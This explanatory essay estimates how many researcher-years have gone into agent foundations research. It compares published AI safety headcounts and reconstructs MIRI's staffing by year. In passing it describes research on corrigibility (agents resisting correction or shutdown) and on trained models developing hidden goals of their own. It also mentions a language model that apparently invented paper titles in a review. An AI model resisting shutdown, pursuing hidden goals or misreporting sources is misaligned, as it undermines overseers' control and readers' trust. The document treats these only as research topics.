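# Estimating the total researcher-years ever spent on agent foundations

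## What counts as a researcher-year of agent foundations?

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on agency, reasoning and decision-making, aimed at making advanced AI systems safe. It covers agents in general, meaning anything that has goals, forms beliefs about the world and chooses actions, whether or not anyone has built one yet. Most of it began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called the Singularity Institute until 2013. The field has always been small. Alex Altair, who works in the field, describes the job in *Agent foundations* (2025) as reading maths books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, with no experiments.

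People want to know how much agent foundations work has been done because they disagree about whether the field got a fair trial. Altair hopes for as many researchers as nuclear physics or cosmology once had, while an anonymous commenter under the same post objects that theorists who never run experiments can't find out that they are wrong. If the commenter is right, adding researchers wouldn't fix the problem. A total would at least give both sides the same figure for how much work has been done.

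A total needs a unit and a boundary. The boundary is the harder of the two, and it depends on what the problems are.

### The core problems

Embedded agency is the problem of how an agent can reason and act when it is part of the world it reasons about. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain it with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, and he plays well by finding the inputs that give the best outputs. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he isn't part of it. Emmy is acting in the real world. She is smaller than her environment, so she can't store an accurate model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can change herself, for better or worse. Her own decisions are also part of the environment she is trying to predict.

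Existing theory describes Alexei fairly well. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It gives an environment whose program $q$ has length $\ell(q)$ the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so simpler environments count for more. But AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. Demski and Garrabrant want a similar understanding of Emmy, which nobody has.

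Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had time to compute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a computer running a known program. An observer could work out the output just by thinking if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, but not if the output depends on a coin toss that nobody present saw.

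Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this second sort of ignorance. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose φ is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, since anything implies a true statement. The laws of probability require $\Pr(A) \le \Pr(B)$ whenever $A$ implies $B$, so a perfect Bayesian has to be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, whereas a sensible person would give φ a probability of about 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that learns to give answers like the sensible person's for late digits of π. It treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements, and sets them so that no trader with an efficient strategy and limited risk can make unlimited profits. The researchers say the algorithm is far too inefficient to use.

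Alignment-oriented decision theory studies how agents should choose, for the sake of AI alignment and not as general philosophy or economics. In the standard puzzle, an agent that values only money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The agent is a program with access to its own source code, and it decides by searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". If it finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant show that with enough time to search, this agent always takes the five. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

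- If a proof of $P$ existed, the agent would find it and take the five.
- $P$ would then be true. The part about the five is obviously right, and the part about the ten is right because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic an "if" with a false condition counts as true.
- So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and the agent can prove this much about itself.
- Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that $\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$, where $\Box X$ means "$X$ is provable". So $P$ is provable after all, and the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

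Thinking for longer doesn't solve this for the agent, because it lacks a sound way to work out what would happen if it did something it provably won't do. Finding one is still an open problem.

### Where the name came from

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) is the research agenda that gave the field its name. MIRI announced it in December 2014, in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), under the title "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". MIRI renamed it in July 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning systems, that it was about to start. MIRI launched that second agenda twelve days later in *New paper* (2016) and planned to spend about half of its research time on each. The phrase "agent foundations" therefore began as a label for roughly half of one small institute's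 work. MIRI has since applied it retroactively, as when Nate Soares calls the 2014 agenda by its 2016 title in the institute's 2018 strategy update. Searching older documents for the phrase will miss a good deal of the early work.

The 2014 agenda had six topics. Four of them came under the heading of highly reliable agent designs:

- realistic world-models, or how an agent can learn about a world that contains it;
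- decision theory;
- logical uncertainty;
- Vingean reflection, or how to trust an agent smarter than oneself when one can't predict its moves.

The other two, corrigibility (getting an agent to accept correction) and value learning (getting it to learn what people want), had their own sections.

One of Soares and Fallenstein's criteria for choosing these topics was that they be "uncrowded". They thought program verification was crucial for building reliable systems, for instance, but left it out mainly because an active community was already working on it. Agent foundations is therefore small partly because its founding document excluded subjects that many other people were studying.

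The boundary moved in October 2018, when Demski and Garrabrant (2018) regrouped the whole programme into four parts of one problem in *Embedded Agents*, the opening post of the series behind their longer article. Decision theory remained one of the parts. Logical uncertainty went under embedded world-models, while Vingean reflection, corrigibility and value learning went under robust delegation, which is about building a successor that keeps to one's goals. The new part was subsystem alignment, which is about stopping parts of an agent from pursuing goals of their own. MIRI, in its review of 2018, described the result as "different angles of attack on a single central difficulty".

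This was probably clearer, but it made the field harder to count. Under subsystem alignment, MIRI's review listed a forthcoming paper, "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems", about the danger that training produces a model with a search process and goals of its own. Its five authors were Garrabrant, one MIRI intern and three outside collaborators. The paper counts as agent foundations under the 2018 framing, but including it would be a stretch under the 2014 list, and most of its authors weren't on MIRI's research staff in any case. Altair's 2025 description is looser still, since it defines the field by method (mathematics, or arguably philosophy, aimed at a real-world phenomenon) and lists no problems.

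If decision theory and logical uncertainty are parts of embedded agency, as in this regrouping, then adding up separate estimates of the hours spent on all three would count many hours twice. It's safer to count each person once.

### Heads and years

Headcount is the number of people who work in a field at a given time, whether full-time or part-time. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one full-time worker, or several part-time workers whose hours add up to those of one full-time worker. A researcher-year is one FTE of research for one year.

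Suppose four people each spend half their time on a field for three years. Each year the headcount is four and the number of FTEs is two, so the total is six researcher-years (4 × 0.5 × 3). Adding up the annual headcounts would give twelve.

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, an international guide to measuring research, defines FTE as the hours a person actually spent on research divided by the hours conventionally worked in the same period. Nobody can exceed one FTE in a year, however many extra hours they work. In one of the manual's examples, an employee on a 40% contract who spends 60% of that time on research and works for only half the year counts as 0.12 FTE (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5).

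Some of the other conventions suit agent foundations surprisingly well, given that a lot of its output appears as forum posts by people with other jobs:

- The OECD recommends leaving out anyone whose contribution isn't appreciable, with about 0.1 FTE (some 20 working days a year) as the level below which to check. A person who writes two good posts a year would usually fall below that.
- What makes someone a researcher is the work they do, whatever their job title or degree. People who plan and manage the scientific side of a project count as researchers. Office and fundraising staff don't, even at an institute that exists to do research.
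- Unpaid contributors belong in the overall total, but statisticians should report them separately from employees.

The manual calls for both measures because counting only people whose main job is research underestimates the total, while counting everyone who does any research overestimates it. The gap can be large in a field this small. MIRI hosted nine research interns in 2018 for about two and a half months each, which is a headcount of nine but at most 1.9 researcher-years. The agent foundations share was likely smaller still, because MIRI was partly looking for engineers for other projects.

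### Narrow, middle and broad

No single boundary will satisfy everyone, so it makes sense to give every total for three.

The narrow scope covers paid researchers who work mainly on embedded agency, logical uncertainty or alignment-oriented decision theory. It is stricter than MIRI's own usage because it excludes work solely on Vingean reflection, which MIRI treated as a central topic in 2014. This boundary is somewhat artificial, since the problems overlap and a researcher could easily work on several in one year. But the narrow scope gives a lower bound that hardly anyone would dispute.

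The middle scope adds four lines of research. Tiling agents is the formal study of how an agent can trust its successors, or its own future self, to keep its goals. (Löb's theorem is again an obstacle, because an agent that trusts a successor on the grounds that it reasons the same way, and that this reasoning is sound, runs into inconsistency in formal logic.) Corrigibility theory is the study of how to design an agent with no incentive to resist correction or shutdown. Natural abstractions is John Wentworth's idea that very different minds will tend to settle on the same high-level concepts, because the structure of the world favours certain summaries of it. The learning-theoretic agenda is Vanessa Kosoy's attempt to build a theory of agents from the mathematics of machine learning, with provable guarantees about how well a learner does.

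It also adds regular part-time contributors. MIRI's list of its 2018 results includes a fair amount of work by research associates and a contractor, whom a list of full-time staff would leave out. The middle of the three boundaries is probably closest to what people in the field mean by "agent foundations" today.

The broad scope adds students, volunteers and academics whose work the field took up. The OECD has a workable rule for doctoral students, which is to count those who receive a salary or grant for their research and be careful with the rest. Academics are much harder to count. Soares and Fallenstein trace decision theory back to Pascal, and work on assigning probabilities to logical sentences back to at least 1955. Counting everyone whose ideas proved useful would include a large part of twentieth-century logic and philosophy of probability, none of it done with AI safety in mind.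 The sensible limit is to count only the time academics spent on the particular work that agent foundations researchers later used, and only in years when the field existed.

Some of MIRI's own research falls outside all three. The 2016 machine learning agenda is excluded because MIRI adopted the name "agent foundations" to mark the difference. The research directions MIRI announced in 2018 are also excluded, though less clearly. They involved building software to test ideas about new foundations for optimisation, and Soares described them as attacking the same sort of problem "from new angles". But MIRI ran them in parallel with agent foundations and kept the technical details private, so an outsider can't tell how much of that time would qualify. Accepting Soares's description would mean counting some of those years.

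## What do published headcounts of AI safety say about agent foundations?

Nobody seems to have published a headcount of agent foundations researchers alone. Several people have tried to count everyone in AI safety, and a couple broke their totals down finely enough to pick out the theorists. These counts are rough (one of the more careful ones took about two days) and often disagree, but they show how big the field looks from outside.

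### Counting by organisation

Stephen McAleese has estimated the size of the AI safety field twice. The second estimate, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), uses a spreadsheet of about 70 organisations doing technical research, with a founding year, a category and a number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) for each. McAleese found organisations using Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then looked at their team pages, LinkedIn and publications. McAleese called the final FTE number for each organisation an "intuitive guess".

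The first version came to 645 FTEs. A reader then noticed that Apart Research, a safety organisation that runs hackathons, had two rows, one with 10 FTEs and one with 40. McAleese replaced them with a single row of 30. The corrected version gives a total of 629, of which 604 were at organisations still active in 2025. (The drop should be 20, and it is: the rows in the first version add up to 649, not 645.)

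Four organisations have the label "agent foundations":

| Organisation | Founded | Closed | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | 2024 | 10 |
| CORAL | 2017 | | 2 |
| Dovetail Research | 2022 | | 5 |
| Orthogonal | 2023 | | 1 |

That makes 18 FTEs ever listed, of which 8 were still active in September 2025, about 1.3% of the active total. CORAL is Vanessa Kosoy's group, which works on the learning-theoretic agenda, and Dovetail is Alex Altair's. Orthogonal is Tamsin Leake's group, and its main project is a plan to give an AI a goal written entirely in formal mathematics. McAleese counts MIRI as a technical research group only until 2024, but it still exists and is listed separately among non-technical organisations as an advocacy group with 5 FTEs.

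Only MIRI's row clearly belongs in the narrow scope, though some of the ten people it counts may have been working on other things. CORAL belongs in the middle scope by definition, and Dovetail and Orthogonal could belong in either.

The figure of 8 is probably too low for the middle scope, for two reasons. First, McAleese gives each organisation only one label. The Alignment Research Center (4 FTEs) is under "theoretical AI safety research" and Vincent Conitzer's group (8 FTEs) is under "multi-agent alignment", although Conitzer's group has published on bounded rationality and on games where players forget things, both of which are close to decision theory. Second, the count omits some people who have no organisation to be counted under, such as John Wentworth, who originated the natural abstractions work, and Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*. Working alone doesn't by itself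 rule anyone out, since McAleese gives one-person rows to Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy.

### Counting by research agenda

Arb Research publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, organised by research agenda instead of by organisation. The reviewers call it shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the field and spent only about two hours on each entry in 2025 (about one hour in 2024). From a year of alignment papers and posts, they kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links. They used only public information, and they admit that they mostly capture work on problems one can already write a paper about. This makes the review poorly suited to covering agent foundations, where much of the work is finding out what the problem is.

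Each entry has a space for the number of FTEs. In the 2025 edition the space for agent foundations is blank. The reviewers did fill it in for several neighbouring agendas that fall within the middle scope:

| Agenda | FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Agent foundations | blank |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |
| Tiling agents | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory (mostly corrigibility) | 1–10 |
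| Other corrigibility | 1–10 |

These figures add up to 7 to 43 FTEs before counting agent foundations itself, but the total isn't reliable because "1–10" looks more like a way of writing "a few" than a real range. Demski is the only person the reviewers name under tiling agents, so it's hard to believe that ten people were working on it full-time.

The entries also overlap, because the reviewers let people and work appear in several places. Demski is listed under both agent foundations and tiling agents, Sam Eisenstat under agent foundations and natural abstractions, and Wentworth under natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory. Adding up the entries therefore counts some people twice.

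Counting each person named in the six entries once gives at least 20 people, a more useful figure than 7 to 43 FTEs. This is a headcount, not a number of FTEs, and it misses anyone the reviewers didn't name. It is compatible with McAleese's 8 FTEs plus some independents and part-timers.

The 2023 edition gave smaller and more definite numbers: 2 FTEs for the learning-theoretic agenda, 3 for behaviour alignment theory, and 2 with a question mark for natural abstractions. The reviewers warned that the document probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims and asked for corrections, which some readers supplied. For example, someone from a programme that uses causal models to define what an agent is commented that it had 4 to 8 full-timers, depending on how one counts small fractions of PhD students' time, and the programme's entry now gives that range. So at least some of these figures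 come from people who would know, but a reader usually can't tell which.

Errors do get through. After the 2025 edition came out, a commenter from AE Studio, a company with its own entry, reported that the titles of its three listed outputs didn't match any real papers or posts, although the links worked. The commenter suspected that a language model had made up the titles. This doesn't directly affect the FTE figures, but it's a reason not to rely on any single cell.

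### Older counts

McAleese's earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), has no category for agent foundations. McAleese estimated that there were 277 full-time technical researchers (range 99 to 558), including 10 at MIRI (range 5 to 20). McAleese first put MIRI at 15, then lowered the figure after checking the institute's website, which listed Nate Soares as leader and nine research staff. A second table in the post, which McAleese used to plot the field's growth, still has MIRI at 15.

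The biggest row in the 2022 count is "Other", with 80 people. McAleese compiled it by hand from people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, and who didn't work at any listed organisation. It includes independent researchers such as Wentworth, trainees on research programmes, and master's and PhD students. Most agent foundations work outside MIRI was probably done by people in that row, but the published table doesn't show how many of them worked on it. The 2022 count therefore gives only about 10 researchers at MIRI, not all of them necessarily on agent foundations, plus an unknown share of the 80.

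A list of jobs with start and end dates would be much better for estimating researcher-years than a headcount on one day. AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in AI safety that Issa Rice started in October 2017, has roughly that structure, but Rice hasn't added many of the dates because they are difficult to find. The criteria for inclusion are also loose. A couple of blog posts can be enough, and Rice has included people who do general work such as office management. The main gaps are individual researchers, former staff and interns, who make up a fairly large part of agent foundations.

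Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, gives AI Watch's raw count as 778, but warns that it had many false positives and no big update since 2018. Leech also found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and knew 37 of them to be full-time. Those 37 were spread across all of alignment, so the number in agent foundations must have been smaller. AI Watch had not obviously improved by around 2022, when a commenter searched it for Wentworth and the Alignment Research Center and found neither.

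Estimates for the years around 2018 are vaguer still. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the number of people working on making AI safe at fewer than 100 in 2017. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd later gave about 30 technical researchers for the same year, in a thread that McAleese cites. Todd has since put the number working on misalignment in the thousands, based on his knowledge of the organisations, and mentions newer estimates that 80,000 Hours commissioned but hasn't published. None of these figures is broken down by topic, but they suggest that agent foundations is a much smaller fraction of AI safety now than it was in 2017, mostly because the rest of the field grew.

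### Counting the same people twice

One way to test these counts is to see what happens when different people count the same thing. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours did this for the whole field. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated the number of technical FTEs in three ways:

- going through the organisations in AI Watch gave 196, with a 90% interval of 76 to 536;
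- adapting Leech's method, which includes a share of academic computer science, gave 580 (125 to 1,848);
- adapting McAleese's 2022 table gave 267 (110 to 552).

The highest estimate is about three times the lowest, even though Hilton applied the same definitions throughout. Hilton took the geometric mean, about 312, and argued that more work on the estimate wouldn't be worthwhile because the field would look neglected anyway. That argument is reasonable for someone choosing a career, but less so for someone adding up the work done in one small part of the field, where an error of five people could easily double the answer.

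Counts of single groups disagree even more. Some of the largest disagreements come from an older count by Leech that others kept quoting. A commenter checked it against staff pages in about 2022. The table below includes two groups outside agent foundations, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, because the same people also counted MIRI using the same methods.

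| Group | Lower figures | Higher figures |
|---|---|---|
| Dovetail | 2 on average over 2024 (Altair) | 5 in 2025 (McAleese); 1–10 in 2024 (Arb) |
| MIRI | 9 on its research staff page; 10 or 15 (McAleese) | 40 (Leech) |
| CHAI | 24 for the entire staff | 41 (Leech) |
| FHI, AI safety only | 4 in the safety group | 34 (Leech) |

Leech explained that the CHAI figure included PhD students and that the FHI figure included people on a research scholars programme, which Leech had expected to grow but which didn't. For MIRI, Leech had heard from people with connections there that it employed many more people than its team page showed. This might well have been true, since another commenter who thought 40 was too high still guessed that the real number was above 9. But because much of MIRI's work was private at the time, nobody outside could say how many of the extra people, if there were any, were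 working on agent foundations.

Dovetail is the most useful case because it's squarely within the field and its founder, Altair, has commented on its size. Altair's correction to Dovetail's entry in Arb's 2024 review left five people listed but gave the group's size as 2 FTEs. McAleese's figure of 5 FTEs, from the following year, may therefore be a headcount. Dovetail could also have grown, in which case both figures are right. If other rows in McAleese's table also give headcounts, the 8 active FTEs would really be 8 people, some of them part-time.

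### Who never gets onto a list

One commenter, who works on technical AI safety in academia, objected that McAleese had counted people who work at AI safety organisations, which leaves out many researchers who do safety work without calling it that or who do it in university departments that nobody would think of as safety organisations. The commenter accepted that not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety, but expected the undercount to be larger than the overcount.

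McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a researcher who splits their time between ordinary work on language models and new alignment methods, and who wouldn't appear in the spreadsheet. McAleese also suggested adding an "other" category, as in 2022. The headcount can also be too high. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese counted as 25 non-technical FTEs, guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant.

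This objection is probably weaker for agent foundations than for AI safety as a whole. A machine learning academic can do a lot of safety research without calling it that, since robustness or interpretability papers are useful either way. A logician who studies self-reference without any interest in AI isn't doing agent foundations under any of the three scopes, unless the field takes up their work. Headcounts of agent foundations are more likely to miss independent researchers who live on a grant or post in the evenings, because they don't belong to an organisation. There may not be many of them, but even a few would substantially change a total of 8.

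Another reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. The 2022 post put the number of technical researchers in 2016 at fewer than 50, while the 2025 post put it at more than 100 for the same year. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering groups that have existed for years, the true current figure is probably 50–100% higher than the estimate. Applied to agent foundations, that would turn 8 FTEs into about 12 to 16. But McAleese pointed out that part of the jump came from a change in how the spreadsheet handled growth, so the correction is likely too large, although its direction seems right.

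### Multiplying by age

Multiplying each group's size in these lists by its age gives a badly wrong estimate of total researcher-years, and almost all of the error comes from MIRI. This method gives 10 × 24 = 240 researcher-years for MIRI. Doing the same up to 2025 adds 16 for CORAL, 15 for Dovetail and 2 for Orthogonal, for a total of 273.

If $n(t)$ is the number of FTEs in a group $t$ years after it started, then its researcher-years after $T$ years are

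$$\int_0^T n(t)\,dt.$$

Multiplying the latest size by the age gives $n(T) \cdot T$. The two are equal only if the group has, on average, been as big as it was on the day somebody counted it. Most research groups start small, so the shortcut usually gives too much. Taking MIRI's 10 FTEs and 24 years as given, the answer depends almost entirely on how one imagines the growth:

- With a constant size, the total is 240.
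- With growth in a straight line from zero, it is half of that, or 120.
- With growth of 21% a year, the rate McAleese fitted to technical AI safety as a whole, it is $\frac{10}{g}\left(1 - e^{-gT}\right)$ with $g = \ln 1.21 \approx 0.19$, which comes to about 52.

None of these is an estimate of MIRI's real total. They show only that one snapshot is compatible with totals that differ by a factor of more than four. One more data point helps a lot in choosing between them. MIRI had three research fellows in mid-2015, while the constant-size version implies ten people at that time, the straight line about six and the exponential about two.

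McAleese's growth curve for the whole field has the same problem. The 2022 version assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line since its founding. The simpler 2025 version uses each organisation's current size for every year it has existed, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. The organisations in the spreadsheet that existed by 2015 total 56 FTEs, and the total rises to 108 in 2016 because five more rows start that year at full size. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research. McAleese agreed that the 2015 figure was too high, and suggested that starting each group at 1 FTE and growing it steadily would be more realistic, though still wrong for groups that grow fast and then level off.

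MIRI is an especially bad fit for any smooth curve. Its 24 years start in 2000, long before the 2014 agenda, and it later split its researchers between that agenda and others. The method also fails for a group that has closed. A count of MIRI's technical researchers after 2024 on McAleese's terms would be zero, so multiplying it by any number of years would give an estimate of zero researcher-years.

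## How many people did MIRI employ on it each year?

MIRI had about one researcher until 2014 and about 20 in 2020. Much of that growth came from engineers MIRI hired for a different programme, and MIRI probably never had more than about six people working full-time on agent foundations. Adding up the years gives roughly 30 to 65 researcher-years, far below the 240 from multiplying MIRI's size by its age.

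The staff column in the table below is an average over the year, so a person who joined in September counts as a third. It leaves out associates, interns and AI governance staff. Apart from one round number in 2016, MIRI never published the share of its research time that went to agent foundations, so the shares are estimates, and the researcher-years are calculated from them. Staff numbers marked "est." are guesses for periods without a public count.

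| Years | Research staff | Share on agent foundations | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 2003–2005 | 1 | 0–50% | 0–1.5 over three years |
| 2006–2012 | 1 | 0–25% | 0–1.8 over seven years |
| 2013 | 1 | 50–100% | 0.5–1.0 |
| 2014 | 2.7 | 81–100% | 2.2–2.7 |
| 2015 | 4.1 | 88–100% | 3.6–4.1 |
| 2016 | 6.5 | 50–79% | 3.3–5.1 |
| 2017 | 9 | 25–50% | 2.3–4.5 |
| 2018 | 12 | 25–50% | 3–6 |
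| 2019 | 16 | 19–38% | 3–6 |
| 2020 | 20 | 15–30% | 3–6 |
| 2021 | 15 (est.) | 20–40% | 3–6 |
| 2022 | 9 | 33–67% | 3–6 |
| 2023 | 9 (est.) | 33–67% | 3–6 |
| 2024 | 5.5 (est.) | 14–73% | 0.8–4.0 |
| 2025 | 2 (est.) | 0–100% | 0–2 |
| 2026, to November | 2 (est.) | 0–100% | 0–1.8 |
| Total | | | about 30–65 |

The shares follow MIRI's use of "agent foundations", which includes tiling agents and corrigibility, so they fit the middle scope better than the narrow one. The narrow figures would be somewhat lower, but it's hard to say by how much because the same people worked across topics. In 2015 alone, Benya Fallenstein worked on logical uncertainty, decision theory and Vingean reflection.

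### 2000 to 2013

MIRI's earliest work doesn't count under any scope, because it wasn't safety research. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and MIRI now describes its original goal as speeding up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its first technical project was a programming language called Flare, which it launched in 2001 and cancelled in 2003.

Around 2003 Yudkowsky decided that he had been wrong to expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral, and MIRI turned to what people now call the alignment problem, but it had hardly anyone to work on it. According to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky was still looking for an executive director and some "extremely bright programmers" in April 2003. An executive director and an advocacy director arrived in 2004, but there is no sign of a second researcher.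 Yudkowsky's main paper from this period, "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", is about which values an AI should have, and it's debatable whether that counts as agent foundations. The range for this period is therefore zero to half a person.

According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, its main aim from about 2006 to 2012 was to build communities. MIRI ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky spent much of this time writing the blog posts that led to LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. Some of the posts were about decision theory, which is why the high estimate for these years isn't zero.

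This count leaves out Ben Goertzel, MIRI's director of research from 2007 to 2010, because his work for MIRI was limited to OpenCog, a project to build a general AI. It also leaves out the 11 interns whom Google paid to work on OpenCog in the summer of 2008. Goertzel stepped down after MIRI lost interest in the project.

The Timelines wiki lists events rather than all employees, so it may well omit junior researchers or some of the visiting fellows whom MIRI hosted from 2009. The error is unlikely to be large, because one more full-time researcher who spent a quarter of their time on relevant problems for all seven years would add less than two researcher-years.

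In a short summary of its history, MIRI (2025) told donors that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research on building smarter-than-human AI safely. Taken literally, this would mean MIRI did over a decade of alignment research before the 2014 agenda. The more detailed account from January 2024 is easier to believe because it fits the staff appointments and the conferences.

The mathematical work began in earnest in November 2012, when MIRI held a week-long workshop on logic, probability and reflection. In April 2013 it announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematics, and it held five more of these workshops that year. They took up 50 days in total, so attending all of them would add only about a quarter of a researcher-year per person. MIRI had no new full-time researchers until March 2014. The estimate counts 50–100% of Yudkowsky's time in 2013, partly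 because he was also writing a long Harry Potter novel in instalments, which he finished in March 2015.

### 2014 to 2016

Fallenstein and Nate Soares joined in March 2014. Yudkowsky was there all year and the other two for ten months each, which makes 32 months of work, or 2.7 years. The low estimate counts Yudkowsky as half-time.

The best-documented year is 2015, because Bourgon (2016), in a review of the year for MIRI, gave the month in which each researcher joined:

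| Researcher | On the research team in 2015 | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | all year | 12 |
| Benya Fallenstein | all year | 12 |
| Nate Soares | until he became executive director in June | 5 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | from March | 10 |
| Jessica Taylor | from August | 5 |
| Andrew Critch | from September | 4 |
| Scott Garrabrant | from December | 1 |

These add up to 49 months, or 4.1 years. MIRI ended the year with six researchers, so using the December headcount would overstate the year's work by almost half. The team had three members in both January and mid-2015, but in between LaVictoire had joined and Soares had moved into management.

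Counts based on hiring announcements can also be too high. MIRI (2015) announced in August that Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer, would join that autumn. He put off joining until 2016 and isn't among the four new full-time researchers MIRI reported in mid-2017, so he may never have started.

Nearly all of the research in 2015 was agent foundations. Bourgon describes progress on the 2014 agenda as MIRI's top goal for the year, corrigibility as a medium priority, and value learning as a low one. These numbers exclude AI Impacts, the separate project for Katja Grace's forecasting work. The low estimate again assumes that Yudkowsky spent half his time on other things.

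In September 2016 MIRI had seven technical research staff (six research fellows and one assistant research fellow), plus six associates and interns (MIRI 2016). It hoped to grow to between 13 and 17. Soares left himself out of the seven because his main job was administrative, but he still did some research, which would count under the OECD's rules. Adding a quarter of his time from June 2015 to the end of 2017 would raise the total by about 0.6 researcher-years, which is too little to matter here.

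MIRI's only figure for how it divided its time also dates from 2016, when it planned an even split between agent foundations and the machine learning agenda. It seems to have followed that plan for a while. Between August 2016 and April 2017, it ran four workshops on machine learning and AI safety and three on logic or agent foundations.

The high share for 2016 is 79%, which assumes that everyone worked on agent foundations until MIRI announced its new machine learning agenda in late July, and that half of the work was agent foundations after that. The low share is 50% for the whole year, because somebody must have been working on the new agenda before its announcement, and MIRI also paid Yudkowsky that year to write explanations of alignment for Arbital, a website. Fallenstein had also started by then on an early version of the research that would soon occupy much of the institute.

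### Why 2017 to 2020 is hard to count

The machine learning agenda didn't last long. In 2017, LaVictoire and Taylor left and Critch went on leave. That July, MIRI announced it would do relatively little on the agenda over the next year. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) adds that the work had proved less obviously tractable than its other research.

Most of the people MIRI hired in 2017 were theorists. In March it hired Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff from Google (MIRI 2017). By July it had also hired Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who had both already worked for MIRI as research associates, according to its July 2017 newsletter. If nothing else had changed, MIRI would have returned to agent foundations full-time that year.

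MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) explains that senior staff had concluded that artificial general intelligence was likely to arrive sooner than they had thought. MIRI began its software-based "new research directions", and in December 2017 it set a goal of hiring about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers (MIRI, 2017). Its first two engineers were Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton.

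Soares explained in 2018 that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a rather unusual kind of mathematician, whereas the new work could use good engineers from many backgrounds. This let MIRI grow much faster than before, but in a different field.

In November 2018, MIRI had only two more researchers than a year earlier (MIRI 2018). By December 2019 it had eight more than in 2017, and a ninth, due in February 2020, would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial (MIRI 2019). Counting back from 20 gives 11 research staff at the end of 2017, 13 at the end of 2018 and 19 at the end of 2019, and the averages in the table use these figures. The 11 is an inference, and earlier announcements account for only nine of those people. The other two could be Critch, Soares or people MIRI never announced.

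Few of the newcomers seem to have worked on agent foundations:

- Buck Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun, whom MIRI (2018) announced that summer, had both been software engineers.
- Edward Kmett, a well-known developer of the programming language Haskell, joined to work on making programming languages reliable and efficient. MIRI wrote much of its new code in Haskell.
- Jeremy Schlatter had been an engineer at Google and OpenAI, and Rafe Kennedy came from independent research on existential risk and, before that, a data science startup.
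- Evan Hubinger was working on whether certain methods of training AI systems could produce hidden goals. This is close to subsystem alignment, but the methods were ones that machine learning researchers had proposed, so it's a borderline case.

MIRI was also hiring for agent foundations, but at what it called "a much slower pace". It planned to increase its workshops for computer scientists from eight in 2019 to ten in 2020, while it was considering shortening its summer programme for mathematicians.

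These years are hard to count because MIRI stopped publishing most of its research. Under a policy it announced in 2018, results stayed inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them. Soares argued that a better understanding of how to build an AI that people can align might also help others build a more powerful one, and that it's difficult to tell in advance which insights would do that. He also said that researchers who worried about this while thinking found that they avoided whole areas, and that they could think more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

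The policy means that outsiders can't use papers to work out who was doing what. In 2019 MIRI warned that the work it described might not be representative, and in 2020 it said that its public research was generally unrepresentative of the whole. MIRI may not have known the exact split either. It had a flat management structure and let its mathematicians follow their own research taste, so it may never have officially allocated their time.

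Since the shares are unavailable, it's better to count people by name and work out the shares from that.

The low estimate is three people, Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat, who all have public results in agent foundations from this period. Eisenstat showed in 2018 that a Bayesian reasoner could handle one of the basic problems that had led MIRI to look for non-Bayesian approaches to logical uncertainty, and also proved a version of the tiling result for agents that are uncertain about logic. Demski wrote a series of articles on decision theory and rational belief, though in 2019 he moved towards learning theory, which still falls within the middle scope. In 2020 Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a mathematical framework in which the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up the situation.

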